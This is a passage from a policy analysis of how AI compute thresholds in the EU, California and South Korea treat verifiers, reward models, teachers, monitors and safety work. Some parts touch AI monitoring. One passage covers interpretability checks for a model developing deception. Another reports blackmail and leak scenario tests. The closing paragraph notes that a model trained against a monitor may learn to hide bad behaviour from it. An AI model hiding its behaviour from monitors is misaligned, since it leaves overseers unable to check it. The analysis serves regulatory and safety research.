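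A monitor that screens a public chatbot is harder to exclude. The European Commission regards a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. If a company would not offer its chatbot without the monitor, the monitor is arguably essential. A monitor that suspends users' accounts might also affect their rights.

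The law firm Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* says the exception for purely internal use applies if the model is not essential to a product or service and does not affect individuals' rights. The passage of recital 97 that the AI Office quotes adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". An internal monitor derived from a frontier model might therefore remain covered even if it met both conditions. But the recital also ties a provider's duties to placing a model on the market, so it is uncertain how it applies to a model that no customer ever uses, directly or indirectly.

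A company that has to notify the Commission of an auxiliary model can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. It would need evidence, such as test results, that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The argument might succeed for a monitor that lost most of its general abilities in training. The company must meet the usual duties unless and until the Commission accepts the argument. Showing that the monitor exists to reduce risk would probably not be enough, because the Commission judges systemic risk largely by capabilities and does not accept a model's own safeguards as a reason to remove it from the systemic-risk category.

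California's SB 53 defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A monitor fine-tuned from a model trained with more than 10^26 operations also exceeds that figure, because the total includes the original training run. Whether the monitor was "designed" for general output depends on whether one looks at the base model or at the monitor itself. A developer that used the monitor only internally would avoid the report SB 53 requires when a frontier model is released. But large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally, so the law could still cover an internal monitor.

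### How the rules treat each activity

The table shows whether each activity adds to the main model's compute total. "Unclear" means the rule's wording supports more than one answer. The EU column applies to the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and the South Korean column assumes that the regulator counts only the main model's training.

| Activity | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
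|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the main model's parameters | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Main model writing answers during reinforcement learning | Counts | Probably counts | Probably counts |
| Running a reward model or verifier during training | Appears to count | Unclear, but probably counts | Unclear |
| Training a separate reward model beforehand | Need not count | Unclear | Unclear |
| Training a value function in the same run | Need not count, but its forward passes are unclear | Unclear, but probably counts | Unclear |
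| Training a verifier that later becomes the main model | Unclear, but probably counts | Probably counts | Probably counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | Unclear | Unclear |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | Unclear | Unclear |
| Training a teacher for distillation | Need not count | Unclear | Unclear |
| Evaluations and red-teaming used only for testing | Need not count | Probably does not count | Probably does not count |
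| Red-teaming conversations later used for training | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Training an interpretability tool used only for inspection | Need not count | Probably does not count | Probably does not count |
| Running a monitor after release | Does not appear to count | Probably does not count | Probably does not count |

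## Whether compute that shapes a model should count

The argument that lawmakers should count the compute of verifiers and reward models has three premises: a compute threshold is a proxy for a model's capability, verifiers and reward models make the main model more capable, and leaving out their compute lets developers stay below a threshold by moving work to auxiliary models. All three are partly true, but they support counting some kinds of auxiliary compute much more strongly than others.

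### How well compute stands in for capability

Pre-training compute has become a weaker guide to capability as developers have added other kinds of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's article with Google DeepMind staff compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1 scored 77%. The added training likely took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, although o1 also used more compute to answer each question. The article estimates that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. According to Epoch AI's *AI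 capabilities progress has sped up*, the industry's best score on Epoch's capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models.

These comparisons are a good reason to count reinforcement learning. They also show that operations differ greatly in how much capability they add, so simply adding pre-training, reinforcement learning and verifier compute together has no firm scientific basis. Nobody has established whether an operation in a reward model adds more or less capability than one in pre-training.

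Developers also need less compute each year to reach a given capability. Earlier research estimated that the compute needed for pre-training fell about threefold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold yearly fall for models from 2023 to 2025, with later training included. If a verifier accounts for a fifth of a model's total compute and a rule leaves it out, the count is too low by a factor of 1.25. Efficiency improves by that much in about two and a half months at the older rate, and in about a month at 16-fold a year. Going a year without updating a fixed threshold therefore reduces its accuracy as a measure of capability more than ignoring most verifiers does.

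But some of that apparent efficiency may come from uncounted compute. MIRI's analysis uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, which include pre-training and later training but exclude work such as generating synthetic data. A model that learned from a stronger model's outputs would look more efficient than it was.

A threshold can still be useful if it only has to pick out the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to find the top 10 to 20 models. If every developer's verifiers took the same share of compute, counting them would raise all the totals by the same proportion and leave the ranking unchanged. Counting auxiliary models changes the ranking only when developers differ in how much they rely on them.

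### Whether verifiers raise capability

A verifier clearly affects what the main model learns, but much of the evidence that reinforcement learning works does not show that verifiers using a lot of compute help. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Its rewards came mainly from checking final answers against fixed rules, which takes almost no compute.

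The case for counting is stronger for work that a simple program cannot grade, such as the proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, a poor verifier made the main model worse, but a verifier that used much more compute was hardly better than one that used little. Verifiers therefore affect capability, but capability need not rise with the compute they use. Counting their compute would measure the size of the whole training effort but would be a poor measure of the verifier's contribution.

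### Whether developers would move compute out of the count

Distillation is the clearest example of how developers could do this. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. If only the student's training counts, its total leaves out most of the compute behind its abilities. A teacher above the threshold may create legal duties for its developer, so the gap is most useful to a developer whose teacher and student are both just below the threshold. Two models trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP each would be under the American threshold, although the project took 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in total.

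A developer can do less of this with a verifier. A verifier can grade only what the main model can already attempt, so it cannot replace the main model's pre-training. A developer could replace some of the main model's practice with more careful grading, but Plesner and colleagues' results suggest that the gains from this may run out quickly.

The evidence that developers would respond to a counting rule mostly concerns incentives. Lorica reports a warning in Kaplan's article on pacing AI development that limiting pre-training would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. A threshold that left out verifiers would create a similar incentive on a smaller scale.

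Counting too much compute also distorts developers' choices. Erben and colleagues give the example of model merging, in which a developer combines the parameters of separately trained models. The models' training compute adds up, but capability rises much less, so a rule that counts all of that compute discourages a useful method. Similarly, a developer near a threshold might check each answer once instead of eight times if every check counted.

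### Proposed counting rules

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) makes the broadest proposal. It would count all the compute a developer uses "upstream of the final AI system", including data preparation, teacher models, repeated calculations and versions that the developer discards. The main aim is to close loopholes. The paper notes that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped to train V3.

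Casper and colleagues would exempt resources that anyone can obtain for free. A developer that downloads a public reward model would count the compute used to run it, but not the compute someone else used to train it. Regulators could still count anything the developer itself released within, say, the previous six months, to stop companies from avoiding the count by publishing half-finished models. Casper and colleagues would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society.

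Casper and colleagues' rule would count far more than auxiliary models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. The figures for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. If all the remaining spending went toward the released models and bought as many operations per dollar, counting it would make those models' compute totals about four to ten times as large. The real increase would be smaller, because some research serves no particular model and experiments usually get fewer operations from each hour of chip time. Casper and colleagues accept that it will sometimes be unclear whether basic research belongs to a project.

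Erben and colleagues propose a test for each activity:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs for training that are specific to the model and depend on its current state?

If the answer to either question is yes, the compute counts. During reinforcement learning, a verifier scores the main model's answers, and each score depends on what the main model can do at that moment, so the compute used to run the verifier counts. The compute used to train a reward model beforehand does not count, and neither does the compute used for discarded branches, which Erben and colleagues see as contributing to general knowledge in the field.

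In its May 2024 brief *Measuring Training Compute*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends a narrower count. This count excludes discarded branches and calculations repeated to save memory. It treats separately trained models as one only if the developer has combined them and then trained the combined model. A chatbot and a separate safety filter therefore have separate totals, even if customers always use them together. The brief doesn't mention reward models or teacher models, and Casper and colleagues criticise it for leaving the distillation loophole open.

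The table applies the three proposals to the main activities. "Unclear" means that the proposal does not address the activity directly.

| Activity | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a verifier on the main model's new answers | Count | Count | Unclear |
| Training a separate verifier beforehand | Count | Leave out | Probably leave out |
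| Training a verifier together with the main model | Count | Count | Unclear |
| Training a teacher | Count | Leave out | Probably leave out |
| Running a teacher during distillation | Count | Count | Unclear |
| Generating reusable synthetic data | Count | Leave out | Unclear |
| Training discarded branches | Count | Leave out | Leave out |

Epoch AI's article argues that current rules miss the compute used by teacher models, much of the compute behind synthetic data, and the compute used for reward models. It describes the compute for training and running reward models as invisible to regulators. In the EU, this is accurate for training them, but the guidelines appear to count the compute for running them. The article does not recommend that regulators add up all this compute, because researchers know too little about how each kind contributes and how the kinds interact. It instead suggests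 researching better measures, testing models more widely, and regulating whole companies or particular uses of AI.

Developers rarely specify which rule their published totals follow. Anthropic stated that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026) relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*, but it is unclear whether it also includes the models that graded the answers.

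### Which parts of Tülu's training count

Erben and colleagues try their test on Tülu 405B, whose developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. The process needed two kinds of existing model: the outside models that wrote some of the answers, and a frozen reference copy of Tülu. It also produced six kinds of data: the prompts, the answers, the grades, the selected pairs, the probabilities the reference copy gave to the answers, and the probabilities the model in training gave to them.

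The prompts, answers, grades and pairs are largely reusable. Another developer could train a different model on the same pairs, much as it could use a dataset written by people. Erben and colleagues therefore leave out the compute used to make them, including what GPT-4o used to grade the answers.

During training, the software compares how likely the new model is to give each answer with how likely the reference copy was to give it. The new model's probabilities come from the forward passes used to update it, so that compute counts automatically. The reference copy's probabilities can be calculated in advance and stored, but they are only useful for training a model that started from the same parameters. Erben and colleagues therefore count the reference copy's passes, even though those passes don't update anything.

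The calculation uses about 150 million tokens and 405 billion parameters:

(6 + 2) × 405 billion × 150 million ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

The reference copy accounts for about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP of the preference stage's compute. Training the original Llama model took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 80,000 times as much as the preference stage. Even if the excluded graders and outside models had used a thousand times as much compute as this stage, they would have added about 1% to the total. The stage raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2, which Erben and colleagues describe as marginal. They warn, however, that such methods can improve particular abilities much more.

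The example also shows a weakness in the test. Some of the answers came from the reference copy itself, so they depended on the state of the model at that time, but other models can also learn from them. The compute used to write them would therefore seem to count under the second question but not under the argument from reuse, which Erben and colleagues follow. A similar conflict arises in distillation. Erben and colleagues count a teacher's forward passes, but if the teacher processes a fixed set of documents, its outputs do not depend on the student and could train several students.

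The choice matters more when the reusable data takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 model used compute equal to about 25% of the model's pre-training compute budget, and describes this as an extreme case. Erben and colleagues would not count this compute, although they acknowledge that the AI Act's recital lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

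### Models trained together

Erben and colleagues count only the compute used to run a frozen grader. A harder case is a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks used mainly to make images. The generator produces images, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to make more convincing images, which give the discriminator harder examples to train on. Neither could learn the same things without the other in its current state, so Erben and colleagues count all the compute used to train and run both.

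The same reasoning applies to a verifier that learns alongside the main model. If the verifier is the same size as the main model and checks each answer once, training it on those answers raises its share of a training step's compute from 20% to 43%.

DeepSeekMath-V2 is close to this case, because DeepSeek retrained its verifier on the main model's proofs. The two models were trained alternately rather than simultaneously, but each still depended on the other. By Erben and colleagues' reasoning, the retraining should count, but the verifier's first round of training should not, because it happened before the main model existed.

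In a hypothetical project, a developer pre-trains a base model and makes a verifier and a main model from copies of it. The table shows how much the compute total changes as the counting rule gets broader.

| Compute included | FLOP added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the base model | 8 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning, main model only | 1.2 × 10^24 | 9.2 × 10^24 |
| Running the verifier | 4 × 10^23 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
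| Retraining the verifier on the main model's answers | 5 × 10^23 | 1.01 × 10^25 |
| Training the verifier beforehand | 2 × 10^23 | 1.03 × 10^25 |

If the verifier stays frozen during reinforcement learning, Erben and colleagues' rule gives a total of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If the verifier is trained on the main model's answers, the total rises to 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP and the main model exceeds the threshold. The Commission's exclusion for training auxiliary models would keep the total at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP in both cases.

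Erben and colleagues' rule gives the developer a reason to call the verifier frozen. The developer could pause reinforcement learning, retrain the verifier and start again, then describe each version as a separate model trained beforehand. A regulator could prevent this by asking where the verifier's training examples came from. If the main model generated them, the retraining was part of the same process, even if reinforcement learning was paused for it.

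### Dividing the compute among models

Erben and colleagues argue that even if a developer disclosed everything about its auxiliary models, nobody could reliably work out how much their training improved the main model. If the improvement could be measured, there would still be no accepted way to convert a gain in test scores into a number of operations.

This is a strong objection to dividing compute by credit, but a law can count the compute a developer used without estimating what each part achieved. Regulators already count every pre-training operation without asking which documents made the model better. The same approach works for running a verifier, since each check concerns one main model's answer, and for training a verifier that serves only one main model.

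The difficulty is greater when several main models share a verifier. A threshold applies to each model separately, so the verifier's full training compute can be added to each model's total, even though this looks like double counting. If four chatbots come from one base model, the EU includes the base model's training compute in all four totals, and this is not usually considered an error. Double counting is an error when someone adds the four totals to find the company's compute, or when a single total includes the same pre-training twice. Erben and colleagues avoid the second error for merged models by counting a shared base model once.

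A better objection to counting shared training in full is that it can badly overstate what the main model can do. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 10^24 FLOP and grades its answers with a proprietary model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The small model's total would be 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the EU threshold, even if it remained far weaker than its grader. There is a stronger case for counting a teacher's training than a grader's, because the student learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs, while a grader that returns only a score passes on much less.

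Leaving out shared training and counting each use is simpler than dividing the training equally. Each main model's total then stays the same when another model starts using the same verifier. But a developer could avoid counting a verifier's training by using it for one large model and a trivial second one, so a regulator would need to check whether the sharing was real.

### Whether small amounts are worth tracking

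Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together take less than 20% of total training compute. The developer would certify that the techniques are below this limit, and the regulator could still ask for details if a technique raised concerns. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%.

The 20% figure comes from measurement error. Erben and colleagues found that hardware-based and parameter-based estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They would take the geometric mean of the two estimates, which is the square root of their product. This mean differs from each estimate by a factor of about 1.18, and they rounded that remaining error up to 20%.

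Most verifiers would probably fall below this limit, since the estimates for a run with R1-Zero's proportions were about 3% and 11%. A verifier that used two thirds of the reinforcement learning compute would reach 20% once reinforcement learning used 30% of all training compute, which is about 43% as much as pre-training used. A verifier that used a fifth of the reinforcement learning compute could never exceed 20% on its own, however long reinforcement learning continued, but it might in combination with other techniques.

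The exemption therefore removes much of the compute that the inclusion test adds. A model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of tracked compute and 2 × 10^24 FLOP of verifier compute has a true total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The verifier's share is 18%, so the developer could leave it out and report a figure below the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues reply that thresholds are meant to distinguish models whose compute differs by a factor of ten. That is a reasonable defence of the threshold as a rough filter, but a developer just below it avoids the same duties as one far below it. The exemption would work better if it applied only when the untracked compute could not move the model across the threshold.

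Averaging the two estimates can also hide a verifier's compute. If the parameter formula gives 8 × 10^24 without the verifier and the hardware count gives 1.2 × 10^25 with it, the geometric mean is 9.8 × 10^24, again below the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest looking more closely when the gap between the estimates is large. But a 1.5-fold gap is hardly larger than the average they found, so it would not stand out.

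### Compute bought from outside

When a developer pays another company to run the grader, Casper and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate based on what the developer paid and the market price of compute. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, so $700,000 would buy at most about 10^24 operations. Casper and colleagues also recommend a separate threshold for cost, because an auditor can check a bill even when the amount of compute is secret.

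Estimates depend on the developer admitting that it used the grader. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek, and says that in some of them Claude served as a reward model, grading answers against a list of criteria. A company that hides its identity from the grader's owner is unlikely to report the grading to a regulator.

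The exchanges probably took little compute. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes DeepSeek's use as slight by the standards of training a language model. If Claude had 400 billion active parameters and each exchange involved 5,000 tokens, 150,000 exchanges would take 6 × 10^20 FLOP. All 16 million would take about 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the EU threshold for systemic risk. The exchanges were valuable because of the training that had already gone into Claude, and counting only the compute used for the queries would miss that.

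Cloud companies could help when a developer rents chips and runs the grader itself. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes how a provider can measure a customer's total compute use, which gives an upper bound on the compute of any single training run with that provider. But the measurement would not distinguish a verifier's compute from the main model's, and a developer could split its work among several providers.

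The EU already collects some information about auxiliary models through the public summary of training content that developers must publish. The template reproduced in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) has fields for the models that generated synthetic data, including a company's own unreleased ones. This would reveal many teacher models, but a verifier that only scored answers could go unmentioned because it generated none of the training data.

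## Whether compute spent on safety should be exempt

Some auxiliary models are used to make the main model safer. For example, a reward model may teach it to refuse requests for help with weapons, and a rule that counts the compute of reward models would count that one too. Casper and colleagues would exempt such work, although their rule counts almost everything else a developer does. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety techniques.

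### Why counting could discourage safety work

If compute spent on safety counts toward a model's total, it can push the model over a threshold and bring legal duties that the developer would otherwise avoid. Those duties cost money, so some developers will try to stay below the threshold. If they do so by cutting safety work, the law will have made their models less safe.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and wants to study it with a suite of interpretability tools. Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope took about 15% as much compute as training one of the models it covered. A suite of the same relative size would take 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the total to about 1.04 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. The developer could stay below the threshold by shrinking the suite by about a quarter or by not building it.

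This argument matters only if safety work takes enough compute to change a total. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, some safety research needs a lot of compute, either for upfront experiments or for better monitoring of models in use. But training totals already exclude the compute that monitors use after release, and the EU also excludes evaluations and other diagnostic work. An exemption would therefore make the most difference under a rule as broad as Casper and colleagues', which would otherwise count tests and discarded versions.

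*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much losing safety work could raise the risk of catastrophe. In its economic model, an AI company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving compute early from customers to safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14% in one version and from 75% to 51% in another. These figures depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured.

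Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that a developer undertakes only to reduce risks to society, provided they do not also make the model more capable. Their examples are filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for risks to national security. For each exemption, the developer would have to explain in an itemised report why the activity reduces risk without adding capability, and an auditor could check the explanation.

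### How strong the disincentive is

Crossing a threshold does not stop a developer from releasing its model. Thresholds are meant to trigger testing, as Heim and Koessler recommend, so a developer that crosses one because of its safety work has to do more safety work. Counting safety compute could increase total safety work if more developers accept these duties than cut safety work to avoid them. Casper and colleagues cite no developer that has cut safety work to stay below a threshold.

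A developer can also stay below the threshold without cutting safety work. Suppose its planned total is 1.005 × 10^25 FLOP, including 3 × 10^23 for models that grade the safety of answers during training. To get down to a threshold of 10^25, it has to remove 5 × 10^22 FLOP. It could cut the safety grading by a sixth, or cut pre-training by about 0.5%, which would barely affect the model's performance. Every FLOP of training compute counts equally toward the threshold, so counting safety compute gives the developer no special reason to cut safety work.

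Counting safety compute can lead a company to cut safety work if it discovers late in training that it is about to cross the threshold. By then it can no longer shorten pre-training, so to stay below the threshold it has to cut something from the later stages, which is usually when developers train a model to refuse harmful requests. Training in coding brings in customers, so safety work is easier to cut. The EU reduces this problem by requiring developers to forecast their total compute before pre-training begins, because a developer that plans its safety work in advance can leave room for it.

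The disincentive is also weaker for a company that already has a model above the threshold, since it has the staff and procedures to meet the duties. Such companies will become more common. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. A smaller company whose first large model is near the threshold would still face the full cost of setting up the staff and procedures.

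Counting safety compute toward a threshold discourages developers from spending compute on safety, but probably only slightly when crossing the threshold triggers legal duties. The effect would be much stronger under a compute cap, where each operation used for safety leaves one fewer for everything else.

### Whether safety and capability can be separated

Erben and colleagues warn against excluding a technique because of its intended outcome. They argue that safety techniques are often hard to tell apart from techniques that improve capability, and can themselves make a model more capable. Exemptions would therefore make the compute total less coherent and less useful as a measure. Casper and colleagues accept that there is no clean division, so they want developers to justify each exemption.

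Safety training and capability training overlap in reinforcement learning. Kaplan describes it as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. If a developer mixes coding tasks and harmful requests in the same batch, a single update to the parameters serves both aims.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how far safety scores reflect capability. The title is their term for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They combined the results of 12 capability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models, then compared the models' rankings on safety tests with their rankings on that score and on estimated training compute. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are reversed. The table gives some of the results, with all safety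 tests scored so that higher means safer.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people tend to prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
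| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to bypass safety training | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's views | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

The average correlation between capability tests was about 0.68, so the four tests at the top of the table are hard to distinguish from capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined were closely tied to capability.

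These results are limited evidence against an exemption. They compare finished models and show that more capable ones do better on some safety tests, but not that safety work made them more capable. The results do affect what an auditor should accept as proof that a technique only reduced risk. A higher TruthfulQA score is not enough, because general improvements also raise it. Better resistance to jailbreaks would be more convincing.

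Later studies mostly found weaker correlations between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models take dangerous actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found that higher general knowledge scores went with fewer successful attacks. The correlation was −0.47, but it shrank to −0.03 after adjusting for each model's and each language's average. That adjustment removes the overall differences between models, which Ren and colleagues studied, so the smaller figure mainly shows that a model is not noticeably safer in the languages where its knowledge is unusually good.

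*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that the connection between capability and safety depends on the safety test and the models. Among about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, those with more general knowledge did better at customer service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. They did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44, which weakened to −0.16 when the group was expanded to 40 models. Some models from different developers had similar knowledge scores but quite different safety scores. This is consistent with developers' choices affecting safety separately from capability, although the study did not test the cause.

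Experiments on individual techniques are more useful for judging an exemption, because they compare a model before and after safety training. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) compares methods that change a model's internal activity to make it resist harmful requests. One method left general performance about the same. Another, RepBend, reduced accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 75% to 49%. Both methods had the same purpose, so a regulator could not have used that purpose to predict how either would affect capability.

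Work meant to reduce one risk can increase another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for controlling an AI system's behaviour in detail could help prevent it from acting against people's intentions, but also make it more useful to someone who wants to cause harm. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the paper recommends that research on such techniques include a short assessment of this danger. A developer could attach a similar assessment when it asks for an exemption.

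### Purpose, effect and use in four cases

A regulator could decide which compute to exempt based on why the developer used it, whether it made the main model more capable, or where the developer used the output. These tests of purpose, effect and use can lead to different decisions about the same auxiliary model.

A classifier that only blocks harmful requests to a chatbot may also be meant to protect the company from bad publicity and lawsuits, so it might fail a strict test of acting "only" for society's benefit. A test based on how the classifier is used gives a clearer answer. Its output determines whether a user gets a reply and never changes the chatbot's parameters, so its compute can be left out of the total.

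An auditor would need a log of when the classifier ran, which version ran, how much compute it used and whether any of its output later entered training. Dean and Larsen propose a company-wide log with a field for whether a model's output feeds into training, but they require that field only for work done for customers or the company's own staff, so a regulator would need to extend it to monitoring. The auditor should also check the training jobs, because a list of the data and models each job used would reveal a connection missing from the monitoring log.

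A reward model for refusals is harder to classify. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly expect a safe answer to be helpful as well, for example by explaining why the model cannot do what the user asked. A reward model built to that standard also teaches the chatbot to write better answers. Its scores change the chatbot's parameters, so the compute should normally count. If the law has an exemption like Casper and colleagues', it should depend on the reward model's effect, because a developer can describe almost any such model as a safety measure.

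The developer could measure the effect by training two copies of the chatbot from the same starting point, one with the refusal reward and one without, and comparing them on tests chosen in advance. The tests should include harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. A chatbot that learns to answer more of these has become more useful even if its math and coding scores stay the same. The auditor would need both sets of results, the reward model's instructions and training examples, and the mix of prompts used in training.

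This comparison requires running the training stage twice. If the stage takes 10^23 FLOP, the developer has to use about another 10^23 to justify leaving out part of the first. Small gains may also be impossible to distinguish from chance. Few developers would bother unless they were close to a threshold, since it would be simpler to count the compute.

If a verifier starts as a monitor and later supplies a training signal, whether its compute should be exempt changes over time. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version of this idea. Researchers would watch a model during training for signs that it was developing the internal machinery for deception, then adjust the training to penalise that development. The monitor's purpose stays the same, but once the penalty begins, its output helps determine the main model's parameters. Its compute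 should count from that point, because the exemption should depend on how the monitor is used rather than on its purpose.

Stored output makes it harder to decide when a monitor's compute should start to count. Suppose a monitor with 8 billion parameters reads a trillion tokens of conversations, which takes 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. A year later, the developer trains the main model on the 1% of conversations that the monitor flagged. Counting only the flagged conversations would add 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP, but under the European Commission's reasoning about discarded samples, all 1.6 × 10^22 would count. The smaller figure is more reasonable if the developer was going to monitor every conversation anyway. An auditor would need dated records that link each training example to the monitor's run, and records of any earlier plans to use the flags for training.

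The remaining case is an interpretability suite whose findings improve the next model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists both diagnosing and editing models as aims of interpretability research. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) adds that such research can diagnose failures in training from human feedback and suggest improvements. For example, researchers might discover that a model gives wrong answers when a feature linked to flattery is active, and then choose training data that makes its successor both safer and more accurate.

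Casper and colleagues' condition could remove the exemption in this case, because the work had a side effect on capability. But the benefit may appear only after the developer has reported the first model's total, and nobody could say how many operations a researcher's insight was worth. A better test is how the suite's output reached the next model. If people learned something from it and changed their plans, the suite's compute can stay out of the next model's total, as compute for other research does under the EU guidelines. If software used the suite's readings to reward or edit the next model, the compute used to produce those readings should count toward that model's total.

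An auditor could check for direct use by searching the logs for training jobs that loaded the suite's parameters. It is harder to trace whether staff changed the developer's training methods because of interpretability findings. The developer could list such changes, but the list would depend on what its staff remembered and chose to disclose.

### Four ways to write the rule

The table compares the main options for a hypothetical model, starting from a broad rule that counts all the compute in a project. "Full exemption" leaves out all the compute the developer spent on safety, which is more than Casper and colleagues propose to exempt. "Until used in training" counts a safety tool's compute only if the tool's output is used in training. "Listed separately" leaves all safety compute out of the total but requires the developer to report it.

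| Activity | FLOP | Full exemption | No exemption | Until used in training | Listed separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the main model | 9.75 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Building a classifier that only blocks requests | 6 × 10^19 | Left out | Counts | Left out | Listed |
| Running a reward model for refusals | 2 × 10^23 | Left out | Counts | Counts | Listed |
| Running a former monitor as a training signal | 1 × 10^23 | Left out | Counts | Counts | Listed |
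| Building an interpretability suite | 5 × 10^23 | Left out | Counts | Left out | Listed |
| Total | | 9.75 × 10^24 | 1.06 × 10^25 | 1.01 × 10^25 | 9.75 × 10^24 |

A full exemption protects safety work best, but it rewards developers for relabelling other work as safety work. The developer in the example could lower its total further by describing some of its general instruction-following training as safety training. An exemption would add a financial reason to present capability gains as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues observe companies are especially likely to do when they face public pressure or regulatory scrutiny.

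*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) addresses a similar problem in designing limits on capability research. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some work that does not improve capability than miss some that does. They exclude narrow safety work from their definition of capability research, but suggest dropping that exclusion if it proves too hard to apply.

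Having no exemption is the simplest option, and its effects depend on how much compute the basic rule counts. Erben and colleagues' rule leaves out the blocking classifier and the interpretability suite without an exemption, and gives the same total as "until used in training". In practice, they disagree with Casper and colleagues mostly about safety training that changes the main model itself.

Safety training can take very little compute. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 100,000 examples of refusals, at 1,000 tokens each, takes about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.002% of the EU threshold. Reinforcement learning with large reward models could take far more, but it is also the kind of training in which safety and capability are hardest to separate.

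If the exemption ends when a tool feeds into training, auditors can check logs without judging anyone's motives. But developers near a threshold then have a reason to keep safety tools out of training, even though some of them would do the most good there. Keeping monitors out of training may sometimes be desirable, because a model trained against a monitor may learn to hide bad behaviour from it, and the developer then loses a reliable way to check the model.

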